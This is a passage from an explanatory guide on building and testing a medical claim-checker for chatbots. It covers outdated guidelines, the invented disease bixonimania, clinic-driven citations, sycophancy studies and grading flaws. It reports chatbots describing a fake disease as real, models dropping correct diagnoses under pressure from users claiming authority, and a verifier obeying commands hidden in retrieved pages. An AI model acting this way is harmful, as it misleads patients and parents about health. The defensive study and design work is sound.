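An answer can be incomplete without being clinically incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol left out part of the change in about 22% of cases, but only about 8% of its answers were clinically incorrect. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from the Qwen3-4B part of the study, found 144 incomplete, and judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. Typical faults included a missing condition or the wrong group of patients. A chatbot would make this kind of mistake if it told every English parent that "the second dose is now at 18 months".

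Qwen3-4B had the most trouble when new advice replaced old advice outright. It recognised 94.5% of these changes but fully incorporated 41.1%. Telling it to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers with leftover old advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. A checker therefore still needs to compare the answer's conditions with the new text, even with a better prompt. GPT-5 graded the answers and had also extracted and verified the changes, which could have biased its grading. However, a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found almost the same gap between recognition and incorporation.

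Zeng's team drew on guideline histories assembled by Guan, Jin and colleagues (May 2026). Their paper, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used the histories to build TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions that each include the current answer, an outdated one and two other wrong ones. Without documents to consult, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each chose the current answer about 71% of the time. GPT-5 chose the outdated answer 15% of the time and GPT-4.1 chose it 17% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping sharply at a model's training cutoff, so a builder can't assume that a model knows everything published before that date.

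The models were even less accurate about when guidance had changed. Their accuracy on earlier guidelines was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current ones. Guan and colleagues also asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026, and GPT-5 correctly identified when the old recommendation was replaced in only 3.6% of cases. Search tools changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by between −3.15 and +14.14 percentage points. In one failure, the tool found the right guideline along with other web pages, but the model still answered incorrectly. A checker should take validity periods from the documents rather than from a model's memory.

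### The update procedure

Keeping a checker current takes eight steps, most of which need some human judgement.

| Step | Main cost | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Watch sources for changes | Regular visits, some of them manual | Whether an edit changes the meaning |
| Record validity periods | Comparing old and new text | Start, end and group covered |
| Retire old passages | Almost nothing | Exceptions, such as older children |
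| Clear cached verdicts | Checking the affected claims again | Usually nothing |
| Collect new false claims | Daily imports and review of user questions | Which claims matter, and whether two wordings mean the same |
| Relabel training examples | Several annotators per claim | Every disputed label |
| Retrain the classifier | Modest computing time | How much old data to keep |
| Test for regressions | Maintaining a dated test set | Whether to release the update |

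Sources can be hard to monitor automatically. Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive 87 official medical pages with a program and succeeded with 39. The other 48 blocked the program or were unavailable. The builder needs a licensed feed for such pages, or a person to visit them.

Software can help find what changed between versions of a guideline. In Zeng's study, GPT-5 compared old and new guidelines and identified 1,849 possible changes. It then reviewed them and kept the 1,709 that met five conditions, including that both documents supported the stated wording and that the difference mattered clinically. Only 379 of the 1,266 guideline revisions had usable full text for both versions, which is another reason for a checker to store dated copies. A clinician should still confirm any change to a dose, an age limit or a warning, because the same model both identified and reviewed the changes.

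Retiring a passage removes it from ordinary searches but keeps it stored, because the builder may need it later to explain an old verdict or answer a question about past advice.

To clear the cache, the checker needs a record of which passages each verdict relied on, so that it can find every verdict based on England's old schedule. Rechecking 5,000 such verdicts, four at a time and at 0.8 seconds each, would take about 17 minutes. This method misses "unaddressed" verdicts, which may not rely on any passage. A verdict stored before the Indian government's denial would stay "unaddressed" indefinitely, so these verdicts need to expire after perhaps a few days.

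Labelling uses the most human time. Three people labelled each of Cheatham's tweets, and all three agreed on only 62.6% of them. Suprem and colleagues used five annotators and prepared 500 tweets a month to obtain 400 on which all five agreed. That is 2,500 judgements a month, or about 21 hours of work at 30 seconds each, and medical claims would take longer. Old labels also need rechecking. If "the second dose is due at three years and four months" is still labelled true in the training data, the classifier will be trained on a claim that is now false for most young children.

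Retraining too often can make the classifier worse. When Suprem and colleagues updated theirs every month on the previous month's data alone, it lost what it had learned earlier, and its performance fell close to chance after a few rounds. Updating every two months did less damage. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) instead keeps a memory bank of labelled examples from earlier events and adds a small number from each new one. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection towards COVID-19 Vaccination* found that combining models trained on different periods also helped. A sensible schedule would update the evidence daily and retrain the classifier every few months on both old and new examples.

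Before release, the builder should test the new version on claims whose verdicts should have changed and on a larger set whose verdicts should not. C1 should stay supported and C2, which promises lifelong protection from one dose, should stay contradicted. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) gives a good method for testing on new claims, which is to train on earlier months, use the last of them to choose the best version, and test on the month after. The test set has to be reasonably large, because with 87 claims, an accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and a serious drop in accuracy could go unnoticed.

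### When "not yet known" is the right verdict

A builder could automate all eight steps and run them every hour, but early information would still often be thin and sometimes wrong. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. On 27 May 2021 it allowed such posts again. Lu and Setiawan point out that only what people could know about the claim had changed, not the claim itself. The reversal didn't make the claim true, and "not yet known" would have been the better label on both dates.

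In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such uncertainty clears in the news. They collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them. Human reviewers then decided which label the evidence justified at three points in time.

| Evidence available up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the event | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
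| The day of the event | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Three days before the event, the correct answer for 84% of the claims was "ambiguous". About a third were ambiguous by design, so nearly all the others had settled by the day of the headline. Medical questions rarely settle that fast, because a trial or a large cohort study can take years.

Tests on old claims can overstate how well a checker will handle new ones, because they may let it use evidence published after the claim. On AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, Lu and Setiawan found an accuracy of 78.2% with only evidence published before each claim and 84.4% when later evidence was also allowed. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to the smaller amount of evidence with a usable early date. On a second collection, which contained little later evidence,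 the difference was negligible.

An "unaddressed" verdict may mean only that the search found nothing. The checker should use "not yet known" only when reliable sources have examined the question and found the evidence insufficient, or when the event is too recent for good evidence to exist. An example is a claim that a virus strain discovered two days ago is more dangerous to children. Dozens of studies have tested C1, so calling it "not yet known" would repeat the error on the CDC's page. The label also doesn't suit a question about what an authority currently recommends, because the authority's own document can answer it.

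How soon the checker should adopt a change depends on the kind of change. It should adopt a new safety warning immediately. It should adopt a revised schedule on the date the schedule takes effect, once a person has confirmed the text, and a surprising research finding only after independent confirmation.

Delaying an edit for review can also produce bad answers, because the checker keeps using the old passage. Suppose 200 answers a day rely on a passage, and one detected edit in ten is a mistake that would go unnoticed for 30 days without review. Adopting every edit immediately would produce an average of 0.1 × 200 × 30 = 600 bad answers per edit. A two-day review that caught every mistake would reduce the average to 0.9 × 200 × 2 = 360, all from delaying correct edits. If the review took more than about 3.3 days, it would produce more bad answers than adopting every edit immediately. A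 builder who can't staff a quick review might do better to adopt routine edits automatically and have people review only changes to doses, age limits and warnings.

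## Protecting the checker from planted sources and user pressure

Most errors in health guidance are honest mistakes, but some people publish falsehoods on purpose, as an experiment or to sell something. A checker depends on its models' training data, the documents it retrieves and the conversation it receives, so anyone who can add text to one of these can influence its verdicts. Very little text may be enough. A single document can mislead a search, and NYU Langone reports that replacing 0.001% of a model's training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers, the problem that Alber's output screen addresses.

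### The invention of bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer reviewed. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how a language model can turn a passing mention of a condition into a full-blown disease.

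The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), gives the condition a prevalence of one in 90,000. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), lists three authors who don't exist: Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". It also contains errors that a program could detect. It gives the wavelengths of "blue" light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and includes skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

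*Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the answers that *Nature* collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

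A checker could easily have approved the claim that blue light causes bixonimania, a disease that doesn't exist. Keyword search favours rare words, and almost no other document contained "bixonimania", so the fake papers would have ranked first. The verifier would have found that they supported the claim, and no passage would have contradicted them, because there was no real research on the disease. A fake paper about MMR would be less likely to mislead the checker, because the search could also find decades of real research.

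By March 2026 the chatbots' answers had partly improved. According to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, ChatGPT called the disease "made-up" on 11 March but still sometimes described it as a "proposed subtype", while Copilot called it "not widely recognized". More chatbots gave correct answers after the *Nature* article. This improvement is weak evidence of better filtering, because a search for the name now returns many articles about the hoax. A fairer test of the current models would use a new invented disease.

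### Clinics among the cited sources

Private clinics influence chatbots for commercial reasons. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study led by health sciences professor Jeremy Snyder. The team asked six chatbots in five cities whether stem cells can treat Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

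| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

About one in six of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. The study counted links, not false statements, so 23.4% is not an error rate, but Snyder says many of the businesses make unsupported claims about treating the three conditions.

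A checker needs to handle commercial promotion differently from fabrication. The bixonimania trial never took place, so a checker can expose it by searching for the university or the authors. A stem cell clinic is real and may quote real early research while exaggerating the findings, and its web page is not subject to retraction by a journal. The checker should discard a fabricated study altogether. It can still use a clinic's page to confirm what the clinic charges, but not whether the treatment works.

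A financial interest doesn't always disqualify a source. Manufacturers write drug labels, but the checker can still use the ibuprofen label for C3 because a regulator has approved the text. When a seller wrote a source, the builder should find out whether anyone independent reviewed it.

### How wording and format change acceptance

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how often models accept false medical claims. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts. The false claims came from hospital discharge notes to which physicians had added one bad recommendation, health myths on public forums, and short invented cases.

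The neutral prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated, which is the same task a checker performs, but without retrieved evidence. The models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of these prompts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reports that the most reliable model accepted more than 10% of the fabricated claims and the least reliable accepted more than half.

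Models accepted almost half of the false recommendations in discharge notes but far fewer of the forum myths. Several models accepted a note telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Many of the forum myths are well known, which may have made them easier to reject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

The team then reworded the prompts around ten logical fallacies, which is a cleaner test because the claim stays the same. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance to about one in eight. An appeal to authority raised it, as did a slippery-slope argument, which warns that one step will lead to disaster. A model might therefore reject C2, the claim that one dose of MMR protects for life, when the prompt says "everyone knows" it, but accept it when the prompt says "a senior consultant confirms" it. Claim splitting should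 remove such phrases before the verifier receives the claim.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. Many verifiers fall into the first group. They can still compare a claim with a passage, but they shouldn't judge a claim from memory.

### Users who object to a correct answer

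Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the parent that her daughter needs a second dose, and the parent replies that she is a doctor and one dose is enough. If the chatbot then drops its correct answer to agree with her, researchers call this sycophancy.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested user pressure in 1.2 million trials with 500 medical questions and five open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-24B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The simulated user made a false claim either in the first message or after the model had answered correctly. These are the shares of responses that sided with the user.

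| Support for the false claim | In the first message | After a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Invented guidelines and expert consensus | 3.1% | 5.7% |

Invented evidence made the models more compliant at the start of a conversation but less compliant later. This may be because, in their written reasoning, the models examined the evidence more closely when it challenged an answer they had already given. When given no evidence, they more often reconsidered their own answer and abandoned it.

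The odds of a model changing a correct answer were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The rate of such changes also varied by model, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for the DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the responses, including its own, though its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

Putting the verified answer in the models' instructions only reduced the share of later challenges they gave in to from 7.8% to 6.3%. RAG alone therefore won't stop a chatbot from abandoning the information in its documents.

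Stronger pressure has much larger effects. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with three rounds of escalating objections to diagnoses they had got right. Averaged over four kinds of pressure, GPT-4o kept 41.5% of its correct diagnoses and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 86%. When a "Chief of Medicine" disagreed, GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 16% when the user asked it to check again. All these models are now old. Because models can abandon correct answers under pressure, a high score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond to an insistent parent.

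Xiao and colleagues nearly eliminated these reversals by fine-tuning models on examples of evidence-based resistance. This training might also make a model reject valid corrections, so they separately tested whether models would revise a wrong diagnosis when given good evidence.

### Keeping the argument away from the verifier

If a verifier receives only the claim and a passage, the user's job title can't affect its verdict. It also has no earlier answer of its own to revise under pressure. Even if the parent objects five times, the verifier still compares C2 with the same vaccination schedule.

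None of these studies compares a verifier that receives the conversation with one that doesn't. The closest evidence comes from Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, who tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. One of their false claims reported a customer-retention rate of 75% among 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The real width would be about

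2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. When the models reviewed such a claim alone, they identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. When the claim came from one of four colleagues who disagreed in a group chat, they mostly ignored the flaw. Across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

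This supports giving the verifier one passage at a time and having ordinary software combine the verdicts. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed alone, and none identified an impossible p-value in a marketing claim more than 23% of the time. In Omar's results, models accepted many false recommendations with no user arguing for them, which is another reason for caution. Isolation should protect the verifier from user pressure, but it won't protect against a planted document. A verifier given only the bixonimania claim and the fake trial would still return "supported".

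Isolation also has a drawback, because the user may be right. Facts about the child still have to reach the verifier as part of the claim. If the parent cites a study, the checker should look it up as it would a reference from the chatbot, and give the verifier the abstract instead of the parent's description. A stored verdict should then change only when the evidence or the facts about the child change.

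### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Fake bixonimania papers | Clinic pages | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of publishers | Blocks them | Blocks them | Loses sound work from elsewhere |
| Independent confirmation | Blocks them if the checker traces citations | Blocks most | Delays new findings |
| Provenance check | Exposes them | Rarely helps, since the clinic is real | False alarms about small institutions |
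| Retraction check | Works only after withdrawal | No effect | Very low |
| Separating documents from instructions | No effect | Helps only if a page contains hidden commands | Less flexible verifier |

An allowlist, which limits retrieval to approved publishers, is the strongest defence against clinic pages, but it doesn't block false claims from the publishers on it. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) cited the fake research in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. *The Lancet*, which would be on almost any allowlist, published the 1998 paper that started the MMR scare. An allowlist would also have kept admitting the CDC's autism page after the agency rewrote it.

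A strict list also excludes sound new research. In June 2020 the researchers running the RECOVERY trial posted a preprint showing that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators. A journal published the results more than three weeks later, and until then a checker that rejected all preprints would have ignored them. A builder could instead put preprints in a separate collection, where they can prompt a human review but can't make a claim "supported" on their own. Reviews take staff time, and reviewers would have to work quickly in an epidemic.

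Requiring independent confirmation works only if the checker counts original findings instead of documents. The blog posts, the two preprints and the *Cureus* paper might look like five sources for bixonimania, but tracing their citations would show that they all lead back to one team. The rule works least well for rare diseases, where there may be only one good study.

A provenance check traces where a document came from. It can look up the authors' institution, the trial's registration and the papers in the reference list. Three of the nine references in *Bixonimania* have the disease's name in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had invented the disease. The existence check used for a chatbot's references would have exposed them. Some genuine papers will also fail, because registers are incomplete and real reference lists contain mistakes, so a person should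 review any paper that fails. A careful forger could get past the institution lookup by using a real university's name.

Retraction checks take little effort, but they depend on someone noticing the problem. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it and three days after the *Nature* article. *Cureus* took 16 months to retract the paper that cited the hoax, and *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract the MMR paper. After a retraction, the checker should also recheck any verdict that relied on a paper citing the retracted one.

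The remaining defence is against documents that contain commands. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved passage as one stream of text, so it may follow a command in a web page to approve a claim. The builder should mark where each passage begins and ends, and instruct the verifier to treat everything inside as material to judge. Since the model may still follow such a command, the verifier should not be able to send messages or change stored data, and should return only a label and a quotation that ordinary software can match to the passage. These limits also prevent the verifier from following a link or requesting another document when the passage is incomplete.

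Instructing a model to be suspicious is a poor substitute for these measures. Pradhan and Goley told their models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. They measured a source's influence on a scale from 0 (the model ignores the source) to 1 (it adopts the source's figure). The instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05. For GPT-5.4 the reductions were 0.19 and 0.15, so valid statistics lost almost as much influence as impossible ones. A short program can test the width of a confidence interval without making the model more suspicious of other evidence.

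## Measuring whether the checker works

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It raises 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so about 30% of its flags are right. If an answer contains 12 true claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. In practice, wrong flags tend to cluster in the same answers, so fewer answers would have any, but those that did would have several.

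A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags and misses more false claims. The rates behind the second and third rows are invented.

| Threshold | False claims caught, of 50 | True claims flagged, of 950 | Flags that are right | Chance of a false flag among 12 true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 95 | 30% | 72% |
| Stricter | 30 | 19 | 61% | 22% |
| Strictest | 20 | 5 | 80% | 6% |

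The same arithmetic applies to *HalluPeer*, where only about 1.7% of the real peer reviews (20 of 1,161) contained invented content. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 1,141, it would raise 114 false flags, and only about 15% of its flags would be right.

### Thresholds, harm and calibration

The best threshold depends on how bad a missed false claim is compared with a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one penalty point and a miss as nine, the lenient threshold totals 10 × 9 + 95 = 185 points, the stricter one 199 and the strictest 275, so the lenient threshold is best. If a miss counts as only three points, the totals are 125, 79 and 95, and the stricter threshold is best.

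Some misses also do more harm than others. Suppose the 40 false claims that the checker catches would each do 1 point of harm, and the 10 it misses are wrong doses that would each do 8. Its recall is 80%, but it has prevented only 40 of 120 points of harm, or 33%. A builder should report both figures and also score false alarms for harm, since a wrong warning on C1 may delay a vaccination.

Thresholds are easier to set when a checker's score matches how often claims with that score are false. To calibrate the scores, the builder takes labelled claims not used in training, groups them by score and counts the false ones in each group. If 60 of 200 claims with scores near 0.9 are false, the checker should convert a score of 0.9 to a 30% probability that the claim is false. The builder has to repeat this when the chatbot or the mix of questions changes.

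When false claims are rare, these measurements require labelling many claims. With 50 false claims, a recall of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Halving that uncertainty takes about 200 false claims, which means labelling 4,000 claims if one in 20 is false.

An overall figure can also hide poor recall on one group of claims. Suppose 45 of the 50 false claims are in English and five are in Spanish, and the checker catches 38 of the English claims and two of the Spanish ones. Recall is 80% overall, but 84% in English and 40% in Spanish. With only five Spanish claims, the true recall for Spanish could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The builder should therefore collect extra examples for each language, topic and type of claim, and report the number of false claims beside each score.

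### How rubrics miss planted errors

Developers often grade medical chatbots with a rubric, a list of criteria, such as "mentions the second dose", that each earn or lose points. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In *When Rubrics Fail* (September 2026), Farrow and colleagues tested whether this grading penalises false medical statements.

They started with o3's answers to questions from three benchmarks. For each of 13 error types, two models judged whether the answer could plausibly contain such an error. If both judged that it could, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserted one error and left the rest unchanged. A program rejected edits that changed too much. For example, a dosage error could replace at most six tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna then confirmed that the intended error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. The model that inserted the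 errors never received the rubric.

GPT-4.1 graded both versions of each answer on HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 did so on HealthBench Professional.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

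Grading failed to penalise the error in 69%, 84% and 93% of pairs (the sum of the last two columns). HealthBench Professional leaves more facts unchecked because it has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

The type of error made a large difference. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 73% of pairs when the error was advice to wait despite symptoms that needed attention, but in only 20% when it was a wrong dose and 19% when it was fabricated evidence. A rubric writer can predict that an answer about chest pain should mention urgent care, but can't list every wrong dose or invented study. C4, the invented trial of 40,000 children, would probably not lower the MMR answer's score.

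Adding a criterion for each error type raised detection of fabricated evidence to 90.6%, but the grader also marked real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. Rubrics are still useful for catching omissions.

Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. Reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. They disagreed most about four error types, including fabricated evidence, which makes advice more convincing without necessarily changing it. A harm score for C4 would therefore depend on who sets it, so a builder should combine scores from several clinicians.

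### Mental-health replies and human expertise

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on real errors from mental-health chatbots. Three people from groups such as clinicians, patients and caregivers had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disputes. The study found 87 hallucinations in 4,418 replies (1.97%) and 124 omissions in 3,368 (3.68%). An example of an omission is telling a user with thoughts of self-harm to talk to a friend without mentioning a crisis line.

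The team first asked language models to judge each reply directly. In the team's own method, a language model scores narrower features chosen with experts, such as contradictions, implausible names, hedging and professional tone. A small classifier learns from the human labels how to combine those scores.

| Method | Hallucinations: precision | Hallucinations: recall | Omissions: precision | Omissions: recall |
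|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| o3 as judge | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Expert-informed features and classifier | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The precision figures aren't directly comparable. The first and last rows are consistent with a sample in which half the replies contained the error, while the accuracy figures for GPT-5 and o3 are consistent with samples containing far fewer errors. On a balanced sample, the new method's results for hallucinations imply a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Applied to all 4,418 replies, the method would catch about 59 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 885 replies without any, so only 6% of its flags would be correct.

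The F1 scores are also close to what much simpler methods achieve. The new method scored 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions, but flagging every reply in a balanced sample gives 0.667. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.661 for hallucinations. The study does give a good reason to test a judge before relying on it, since GPT-4o mini missed 91% of the hallucinations. But the results don't support Hussain and colleagues' conclusion that their method is suitable for clinical decision support, even under supervision.

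### When experts disagree about the labels

Every score depends on human labels, and physicians often disagree on those labels. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, so larger panels would have disagreed in more of them.

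Differences in how strict individual graders were explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, so replacing a few graders would hardly help. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A clinician who doesn't know the child's weight might reasonably call C3, the ibuprofen advice, either true or unsafe. Test cases should therefore include details like weight, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

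A builder should have at least two clinicians label each claim independently and should publish how often they agreed. If the clinicians still disagree about a claim after discussing it, labeling it "disputed" is more accurate than taking a majority vote. The checker's score on the undisputed claims then shows how often it makes clear mistakes.

### Synthetic errors and leaked tests

Test-makers insert errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. Inserted errors also have a known position and type. But Belikova and Rykov warn in *Mycelium* (2026) that artificial errors may carry traces of how they were made, so a checker that scores well on them may not do as well on a chatbot's own mistakes.

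Farrow and colleagues found such a trace in MedHallu. In about half of the 1,000 examples they examined, the correct answer referred to details of a particular study. More than 85% of the false answers did not. A detector could score well by favouring answers that mention a study, but it would then also favour C4. The team kept only the 490 examples without this problem.

Leakage occurs when a model has seen the test items, or close copies, during training. Public benchmarks are especially likely to leak because developers collect training text from the web. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* proposes generating new examples for each test. A builder can also keep a private test set and compare scores on it with scores on the public one. Rewordings of the same question should all go in either the training set or the test set. Some test claims should be newer than all the training data, since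 classifiers often do worse on later events.

### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

Using a language model to label test claims saves money, but that model may have learned the same falsehood as the chatbot. If that falsehood is C2, the labeling model will mark it true and count a checker's correct flag as a false alarm.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model judged another, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The models tested are now old, but since errors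 overlapped more as accuracy rose, there is little reason to expect newer models to make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but agreement varied widely by task. Hiding which model wrote an answer and randomising the order of answers can reduce some biases. Neither step removes factual errors that the judge and chatbot share, so people still need to label a sample of answers for each combination of the two.

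That sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's totals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as truth. In the simplest correction of this kind,

true share of false claims = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate).

If a judge flags 13.5% of claims, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimated share of false claims is (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

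### An acceptance test in four stages

A hospital or company should set the pass marks before it tests a checker, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

Testing should start with the checker's separate parts. The splitter is tested on answers with planted errors, the retrieval system on claims whose best source is known, and the verifier on those claims with the source supplied. If the splitter preserves 95% of false claims, retrieval finds the right evidence for 85% and the verifier recognises 90%, the system will catch about 73%, assuming independent failures. Separate scores show which part to repair. Clinicians should review apparent failures, because many of Med-V1's turned out to be acceptable answers. For the most dangerous errors, the pass mark can be zero misses. If the checker misses none of 300 planted dose errors, its miss rate on similar errors is probably below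 1%.

Evaluators should then test the whole system on real conversations, where errors occur at their natural rate. Annotators should label every claim in the sample without seeing the checker's flags, because reviewing only flagged claims would never reveal the errors the checker missed.

These conversations must come from the product that people will use. In April 2026, Pu, Chang and colleagues (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026) put 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through both ChatGPT and the API (OpenAI's interface for programs). GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API. Longer answers usually contain more claims, which give the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. With GPT-5.4, 11% of the cited web pages overlapped between the two routes, compared with 17–18% when the team repeated a question on the same route. The medical content differed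 less. In August the team added ChatGPT Health, which didn't activate for eight of the questions, all of them about someone else's health. A parent asking about her daughter might not get the version that a tester had approved.

The checker should also be tested on longer conversations, not just single questions. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) found in *Testing the Black Box* that factual questions produced stable answers, which hid a tendency to agree with users over longer conversations. The test should include a conversation in which a parent repeatedly seeks approval for refusing a vaccine.

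The next step is a randomised trial in which some users get the chatbot with the checker and others get it without. The trial should measure what people know or do, such as whether parents can say that a second dose is due, because people in earlier experiments sometimes preferred a display that didn't improve their decisions. The trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of parents who answer correctly.

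After release, the operator should review random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims. In the opening example, the checker passes 865 claims, of which 10 are false, so a weekly sample of 300 unflagged claims would contain only three or four misses. The operator would need to pool several months of samples to measure recall, but a sudden change in the share of flagged claims can give an earlier warning. The operator should also rerun the earlier tests after any update to the chatbot, the verifier or the sources, and decide in advance which results would make it switch the system off.

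### Harm that outsiders cannot observe

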